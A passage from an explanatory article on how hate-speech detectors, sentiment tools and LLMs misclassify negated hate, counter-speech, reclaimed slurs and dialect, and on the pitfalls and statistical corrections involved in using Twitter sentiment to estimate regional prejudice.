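| All hateful statements | "I hate immigrants." | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 91.0 |

SiftNinja, a commercial service, did best on most of the harmless statements only because it flagged so little, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the rate of missed cases is also known.

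Perspective flagged 96% of the negated hate, in which a negation makes the statement harmless. It also flagged 96% of statements such as "Black lives do not matter", which are hateful because of the negation. Since it flagged both kinds at nearly the same rate, its success on the second is no evidence that it processed the "not" correctly.

As with CheckList, these failure rates do not apply directly to real posts. HateCheck also has no test for irony. Röttger and colleagues left humour out because people disagree about when it is hateful.

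### How opposition gets the same score as an insult

Sentiment scores can confuse opposition with prejudice in the same way. In the invented post "Immigrants are horrible", VADER has a rating only for "horrible", which is −2.5. The score is:

−2.5 / √(2.5² + 15) = −2.5 / 4.61 = −0.54

Someone replies, "I don't think immigrants are horrible." The word "don't" is just outside VADER's three-word window, so the score is still −0.54. If VADER had detected the negation, the score would have been +0.43.

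Two other posts that oppose the insult also score −0.54:

- "Who still says 'immigrants are horrible' in 2026?"
- "How horrible, my Syrian neighbours keep bringing us soup."

The first quotes the insult to reject it, and the second is ironic praise that mocks hostility to Syrians. A longer negation window would not help with either. A researcher who treated negative scores as hostility would count all four writers as prejudiced, although three of them are objecting to prejudice.

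### Recent audits of LLMs and moderation services

LLMs handle negated hate much better than the older detectors, but they still have trouble with quotations. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck. The table shows their error rates, averaged over different definitions of hate speech.

| Test | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 37% | Under 24% | 22% |
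| Hate quoted to condemn it | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Hate condemned without a quotation | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 71% | Under 24% | 48% |

When a post quotes a complete hateful statement in order to reject it, the model has to detect the rejection. This may be harder than applying a "not" within a single sentence.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services with over five million queries. On implicit, mostly machine-written statements from ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. Google's text moderation service flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the toxic ones. It did particularly poorly on statements about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400 when only half were toxic.

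Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 false alarms to find their causes. Depending on the service, 6 to 27% were neutral statements that named a group, 6 to 9% were counter-speech, up to 10% were reclaimed language and 1 to 7% were in a dialect. The services therefore tended to give too much weight to group names, and they often missed prejudice that named no group.

Tools that label emotions make similar errors with dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. They measured African American English (AAE) by features such as the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday", and had only African American speakers of the dialect label the tweets with the most AAE. SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no AAE and 60% of those with more. GPT-4o-mini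 made far fewer such errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often in tweets with more AAE, and missed joy four times as often.

The two sets of tweets had different annotators, which could distort the comparison. But the African American annotators generally reported more anger than the others, which should have reduced false alarms on AAE tweets.

Reclaimed slurs are still a problem in late 2026, as platforms switch to LLMs because Google is retiring Perspective. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the communities concerned had judged about 59% of the uses reclaimed. The systems' agreement with these annotators was close to chance, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a system designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed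 use. All the systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing context. The annotators assumed that each post's writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the LLMs only a definition of the task. A moderator who doesn't know who wrote a post would face the same difficulty. Some of the LLMs, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind the best models of 2026.

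Swapping group names cannot test every case either. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which uses HateCheck to audit four current LLMs, notes that 81 of the templates contain group-specific reclaimed slurs. Replacing the group in such a sentence would change its meaning.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to make a detector less sensitive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that doing this for one dialect also protects its speakers less, because the detector will miss more of the abuse written in that dialect.

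Chance and Chang's results show that an instruction to an LLM can have the same effect. When they added an instruction to Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it did not get better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. With a cut-off of 0.50, the average drop would take a derogatory post from 0.54 to 0.48, and it would no longer be flagged.

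**Balanced training data.** Röttger and colleagues suggest adding more negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs to the training data, though they warn that new examples can introduce new biases. Better data can reduce both false alarms and missed hate, as the gains from training on ToxiGen suggest, but reducing false alarms may also cause a model to miss more hate. In HateCheck, BERT wrongly flagged 64.0% of harmless statements after training on one dataset and 51.5% after training on another, but the share of hateful statements it missed rose from 24.5% to 34.5%. The datasets differ in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

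*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model may be biased even when its training labels are perfect, because it can exaggerate a chance association between AAE and abuse. It proposes adversarial training, in which a second network learns to identify the dialect from the detector's internal representations while the detector learns to prevent this. The method still needs a program to infer dialect during training. It could also make the detector ignore words that mark the dialect but sometimes signal real abuse.

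Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling annotators about dialect would reduce false alarms in the labels that detectors learn from. But nobody knows how many of the tweets that annotators stopped calling offensive were abusive. If some were, a detector trained on the new labels would learn to miss similar posts, including abuse that AAE speakers receive from one another.

**Annotators from the group concerned.** People who know a dialect or community can recognise banter that outsiders mistake for hostility. They may also notice coded abuse that outsiders miss, so using them as annotators may reduce false alarms without letting more abuse through. The main difficulty is finding enough of them. Dorn and colleagues had three, and one or two people labelled each tweet that contained a lot of AAE, so one person's habits could strongly affect the results.

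Choosing annotators by race alone may not help. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own race made no difference to their ratings of AAE posts, but that those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on their labels would therefore learn to make both kinds of error. Screening annotators for such beliefs could reduce both, but researchers would have to justify their choice of scale and cut-off to people who suspect that the screening itself is biased.

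## Using sentiment scores to estimate prejudice in a population

Some researchers estimate prejudice in a population by collecting posts that mention a group, scoring their sentiment, and comparing the share of negative posts between places or periods. They treat a higher share as a sign of a more hostile climate. A classifier that often mislabels individual posts might still be good enough for these comparisons.

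### Negative tweets and birth outcomes in US states

The epidemiologist Thu Nguyen has led a series of such studies. In *The Association Between State-Level Racial Attitudes Assessed From Twitter Data*, Nguyen, Adams and colleagues (2020) asked whether more babies are born small or early in states with more negative tweets about minorities, since discrimination can cause stress, which can affect a pregnancy. They collected 26 million US tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 that contained at least one of 518 keywords. The keywords included neutral terms such as "Mexican" and "Asian", slurs, and topic words such as "racist" and "refugees".

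The researchers used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to mark each tweet as negative or not. They trained it on 19,178 hand-labelled tweets, and in cross-validation it agreed with the human labels 91% of the time, with an F1 of 0.84. About two thirds of those tweets came from general sentiment datasets, so the 91% is weak evidence of accuracy on tweets about race. It does not measure accuracy in finding prejudice, because the labels recorded tone.

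The classifier marked 40% of the tweets about minorities as negative. Nguyen and colleagues split the states into three groups by each state's share of negative tweets and compared the birth certificates of nearly ten million babies. They adjusted for the mother's age, education, smoking and other traits, and for the state's population and economy. Low birth weight was 8% more common in the most negative group of states than in the least negative group (95% interval 4 to 13%).

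White mothers showed the same 8% difference. The researchers suggest that hostility to minorities harms everyone, for example by weakening support for public services. But the most negative states may also differ in other ways that affect all mothers. Preterm births among Hispanic mothers, however, were 10% less common in the states with the most negative tweets about Hispanic people.

Nguyen, Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Twitter-Derived Negative Racial Sentiment as Indicators of Cultural Racism*, extended the work to 2011–2021. They again found that low birth weight was 8% more common in the states with the most negative racial sentiment, with weaker links at county level. They used the same classifier and warned that a different one might change the findings.

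Drew, Merchant and colleagues (2026), in *The association between state-level negative racial sentiment and maternal hypertension*, kept using the classifier so that their results would be comparable with the earlier ones. High blood pressure before pregnancy was 92% more common in the most negative quarter of states than in the least negative quarter. After adjustment the difference was 26%, with an interval that included zero. Among mothers from minority groups it was 36%, with an interval from 1 to 83%.

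Black mothers had 6.2% of the births in the least negative quarter of states and 24.5% in the most negative. The adjustment can only approximately account for this difference, because the sentiment measure and the make-up of the population are so closely linked. Drew and colleagues' own check suggested that a modest unmeasured influence could explain the remaining association.

### What the negative tweets contained

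In an earlier study, *Pride, Love, and Twitter Rants* (Nguyen, Criss et al., 2019), people read 6,600 tweets containing race-related words. About 30% of the tweets were negative, but only about 6% used discriminatory or stereotyping language. Even if all of that 6% were negative, four out of five negative tweets would contain no such language.

The 2019 study used a different classifier, which sorted tweets into "positive" and "not positive" and agreed with the human labels on 74% of them. Only about 25% of the tweets were positive, so labeling every tweet "not positive" without using its text would have agreed with the human labels about 75% of the time.

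A single slang term also appeared in 52% of all the tweets in the 2020 study of births. The term derives from a racial slur, and many people use it casually among themselves. If the researchers counted all these tweets as being about Black people, the term appears in 86% of that group's tweets. One of their examples is a complaint that a basketball team is boring to watch. A state's score for sentiment toward Black people therefore depends heavily on how people who use this term talk about daily life, and many of those people are probably Black.

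Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that negative tweets were often not prejudiced. They also found prejudice in positive tweets, such as one whose writer praised a clean-smelling bathroom and guessed that the cleaners were Mexican.

A score that combines several groups also depends on how often each group is mentioned. The classifier marked about 45% of tweets about Black people as negative, but only 6% of those about Asian people. Suppose these shares are the same in two states. In the first, 80% of the tweets are about Black people and 20% about Asian people, so 37% are negative overall. In the second, the split is 60 to 40, so 29% are negative. The first state looks more hostile, even though its tweets about each group are no more negative than the second's.

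The real rankings fit this pattern. In *Evaluating associations between area-level Twitter-expressed negative racial sentiment, hate crimes*, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2021) report the highest share of negative tweets about minorities in Mississippi (46.6%), which has a large Black population, and the lowest in Hawaii (32.0%), which has a large Asian population. Differences in prejudice may contribute too, but the combined score cannot separate the two causes.

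These distinctions easily get lost when others report the research. *Hate, Health and Social Media*, a University of Maryland news article about a related study of heart disease, refers to states with "the highest number of racist tweets", although the study measured sentiment.

### Comparison with surveys and the Implicit Association Test

The 2021 study also checked the Twitter measure against nearly 868,000 results from volunteers who took the Implicit Association Test online, which measures how quickly people pair a group with good or bad words. In states where the share of negative tweets about Black people was ten percentage points higher, anti-Black scores were 0.09 standard deviations higher on this test and 0.11 higher on a direct question about warmth toward Black and white people.

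Both results are statistically clear but small. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations means that the average person in the more negative state scores higher than about 54% of people in the other state, compared with 50% if the states did not differ. Nguyen and colleagues report these regression results but not the correlation between state averages, which could be considerably higher because averaging removes differences between individuals.

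Evidence from the General Social Survey, which is nationally representative, was mixed. In states with ten points more negative tweets about Black people, respondents had 43% lower odds of blaming discrimination for racial gaps in jobs, income and housing. None of the other five questions about Black people gave a statistically clear result.

There was no clear link with hate crimes against Black people either. The estimated rate was almost identical (a ratio of 0.99), but the interval ran from 0.52 to 1.90, so a large difference in either direction was still possible. Many hate crimes never reach the official statistics, and local police forces report them voluntarily.

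Together, the comparisons suggest that the Twitter measure contains some information about racial attitudes. They do not show that it is accurate enough to rank states, or that changes in it over time reflect changes in prejudice.

### Anti-Asian sentiment during the COVID-19 pandemic

Comparing the same country at different times avoids some of the problems of comparing states. In *Exploring U.S. Shifts in Anti-Asian Sentiment with the Emergence of COVID-19*, Nguyen, Criss and colleagues (2020) applied the same classifier and 518 keywords to 3.4 million US tweets from November 2019 to June 2020. The table shows the share of tweets about each group that the classifier marked as negative.

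| Tweets about | November | February | March | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 9.5% | 9.8% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Black people | 48.3% | 45.2% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 38.2% |
| Latino people | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 13.1% | 21.6% |

The jump in March appears only in tweets about Asian people, and it coincides with politicians' use of the phrase "Chinese virus". Other evidence points to a real rise in hostility. One organisation received 1,843 reports of anti-Asian discrimination and harassment between 19 March and 13 May 2020.

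The size of the rise in prejudice is much less certain. The number of tweets about Asian people doubled between February and March, and many of the new ones were presumably about a deadly disease. When the researchers read 3,300 tweets that mentioned both race and the pandemic, they classed 20% as racism or blame and another 20% as anti-racism. The first category included criticism of the Chinese and US governments, and the second included angry attacks on people who said "Chinese virus". A sentiment classifier would probably mark many tweets from each category as negative.

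Counting hateful messages separately from messages opposing hate gives a clearer picture of prejudice than a single sentiment score. The systematic review *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health* describes a study of 13 million tweets that used one set of keywords for anti-Asian hate and another for messages opposing it. Hateful terms peaked early in the pandemic and then declined, while opposing messages kept increasing. If both kinds of message are negative in tone, a sentiment score could stay level while hate falls.

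In June, just after a police officer killed George Floyd, the negative share of tweets about Black people was almost nine percentage points lower than in May, while the number of tweets rose by nearly half. The researchers' keywords included "blacklivesmatter", so an influx of supportive tweets could have lowered the negative share even if nobody had become less prejudiced.

### Whether errors cancel out in large samples

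Researchers who use simple classifiers often argue that mistakes on single posts do not matter in a large sample. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) made this argument in *From Tweets to Polls*, an influential study of a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. They calculated the ratio of positive to negative words in tweets about jobs and compared it with a daily poll on confidence in the economy. Their word list counted "will" as positive, as in "goodwill", which produced thousands of errors where people had used it as a verb. They expected such errors to cancel out, and the smoothed ratio had a correlation of 0.73 with the poll. Cody, Reagan and colleagues, in *Public opinion polling with Twitter*, also found that Twitter sentiment correlates well with several survey measures.

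These successes depend on the errors staying about the same over time. People presumably used "will" as a verb about as often in one month as in the next, so the error raised every month's score by a similar amount and left the trend intact. O'Connor and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote, where they say that some groups may speak dialects that are harder to analyse. This exception is likely to be common in research on prejudice.

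An illustrative calculation shows the difference. Suppose a classifier finds 30% of prejudiced posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2% of a region's posts are prejudiced, the observed rate is:

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.055, or 5.5%

The table adds a later year in which prejudice has doubled, and a second region where the classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts because people there use more sarcasm or a different dialect.

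| | True rate | Harmless posts flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, first year | 2% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Region A, later year | 4% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Region B | 2% | 8% | 8.4% |

Prejudice in region A has doubled, but the observed rate has risen by only half a point. Region B appears to have the most prejudice, although it has half as much as region A in the later year.

A larger sample reduces only random error. With 10,000 posts, the observed 5.5% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the rise in region A would be hard to detect. With a million posts, the margin shrinks to 0.04 points, which would make the rise clear but would also make the false difference between the regions look just as certain.

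More accurate classifiers reduce the problem. If the true share of hateful posts rose from 2% to 4%, the multi-agent LLM framework from 2026, which found 75% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless ones, would show a rise from 4.4% to 5.9%. GPT-3.5, which flagged 20% of harmless tweets in *Latent Hatred*, would show a rise from 20.9% to 21.7%.

LLMs also add a new source of variation in error rates, because their labels depend on the wording of the prompt, as the 2025 study of tweets about science found. If a research team changes its prompt or model halfway through a project, or the company updates the model, the observed rate can shift even if what people post doesn't change. Relabelling all the posts with one fixed model and prompt avoids this, but the model may still make more mistakes on one region's posts than on another's.

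### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of error, they can work backwards to the true rate. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here 0.30. Specificity is the share of harmless posts left unflagged, here 0.95 in region A. Then:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

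For region A, this gives the correct values of (0.055 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.25 = 2% in the first year and 0.010 / 0.25 = 4% in the later year.

The formula fails if a researcher applies error rates measured in region A to region B. The result for region B is then 0.0344 / 0.25 = 13.8%, almost seven times the true rate and much further off than the uncorrected 8.4%. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every difference by four, including those caused by the classifier's mistakes. With region B's own specificity of 0.92, the formula gives the right answer, 0.0044 / 0.22 = 2%.

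Even separate error rates for each region may not be enough, because small errors in them have large effects on the corrected rate of prejudice. Suppose a researcher checks 500 harmless posts from region A to estimate how many the classifier flags. The true rate is 5%, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The corrected rate of prejudice is 5.8% if the estimate is 4%, but below zero if the estimate is 6%. The correction works much better when prejudice is common or the classifier rarely flags harmless posts.

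The validation of the published state comparisons measured errors in sentiment, so it does not provide the sensitivity or specificity for prejudice that the formula requires.

### Combining hand labels with machine labels

Two newer methods, both from 2023, avoid assuming that error rates are equal. In prediction-powered inference, researchers run the classifier on every post and label a random sample by hand. They then use the sample to correct the total:

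estimate = machine rate in all posts + (hand rate − machine rate) in the sample

Suppose region B has 100,000 posts and the classifier flags 8.44% of them. In a random sample of 2,000, people judge 40 posts prejudiced (2.00%), while the classifier flags 169 (8.45%). The estimate is 8.44 + (2.00 − 8.45) = 1.99%, very close to the true rate. This correction works regardless of why the classifier makes more mistakes in region B, because the sample comes from the same posts.

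Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each post, so that researchers can also study how prejudice relates to other things, such as income or birth weight. A post without a hand label keeps its machine label. A post with one gets a corrected value:

corrected value = machine label + (hand label − machine label) / probability of selection

If researchers select 2,000 of 100,000 posts with equal probability, each post has a 0.02 probability of selection, so they count each error in the sample 50 times to estimate the number of errors in all the posts. They may select some kinds of post more often than others, such as those that mention a particular group, as long as they know each post's probability of selection and none is zero.

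These methods remove the classifier's systematic error, but a poor classifier adds little information. In the example, the 2,000 hand labels alone give an estimate of 2.0% with a margin of error of 0.6 points. Adding the machine labels with the simple formula increases the margin to 1.3 points, because the classifier makes so many mistakes that the correction is imprecise. Later versions of the method prevent this increase by giving weak machine labels less weight. With this weighting, the classifier in the example would add almost nothing, but one as accurate as the 2026 framework would add about as much as 600 more hand labels.

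For a simple comparison of regions, hand labelling may therefore be the better choice. Two random samples of 2,000 posts each would be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 4%. Doing this for all 50 states would take 100,000 labels, or several times as many if more than one person reads each post, and a good LLM could save much of that work. The result would still depend on the annotators' view of what counts as prejudice. If annotators misread one dialect more than another, that error would carry over into the corrected estimate.

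### Who posts and which posts researchers collect

Even if every post were labelled correctly, the scores would measure prejudice in the collected posts, which can differ greatly from prejudice in the population. About one in five US adults used Twitter during the period studied. In their paper on anti-Asian sentiment, Nguyen and colleagues note that 29% of adult users were under 30, compared with 21% of all adults. Cortis and Davis add that people who post about politics tend to be young, politically active or strongly opinionated. Researchers could give underrepresented groups more weight, but Twitter did not require users to state their age or race.

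The users also change over time. Twitter's message volume grew 50-fold in the two years that O'Connor and colleagues studied, so most of the people posting at the end had not been posting at the start. Platforms suspend users for abuse, which can remove some of the most hostile posts before researchers collect them. Stricter moderation could therefore look like a fall in prejudice.

The choice of keywords determines which opinions enter the data. Dubey (2020), in *The Resurgence of Cyber Racism During the COVID-19 Pandemic and its Aftereffects*, collected 16,000 tweets from six days in April 2020 using terms such as "Chinese Virus" and "Wuhan Virus". People who objected to these phrases often repeated them, so a search like this collects both sides of the argument. It also misses hostile posts that use coded terms or name no group. Search tools can also limit the choice of keywords; the one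 used for the 2011–2021 birth study accepted at most 1,024 characters of keywords at a time.

Automated accounts and very active users can distort the totals. For the 2019 study, Nguyen and colleagues examined the most active 1% of accounts by hand and removed those that were automated or mostly posted advertisements. For the 2020 study of births, they removed users with more than 1,000 tweets a year in the data, who wrote 3 to 4% of the tweets. Neither method would catch a large network of automated accounts that each post only occasionally. The later studies also included retweets, so one widely shared post could count thousands of times.

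This work has become harder to check or update since Twitter, now called X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. The tweets in Drew and colleagues' 2026 paper end in 2021. Researchers who still hold old tweets can relabel them using a current LLM and a random hand-labelled sample from each state. To study how attitudes have changed since 2021, researchers must pay for data or use another platform, whose users may differ from Twitter's in ways that correcting for classification errors cannot fix.
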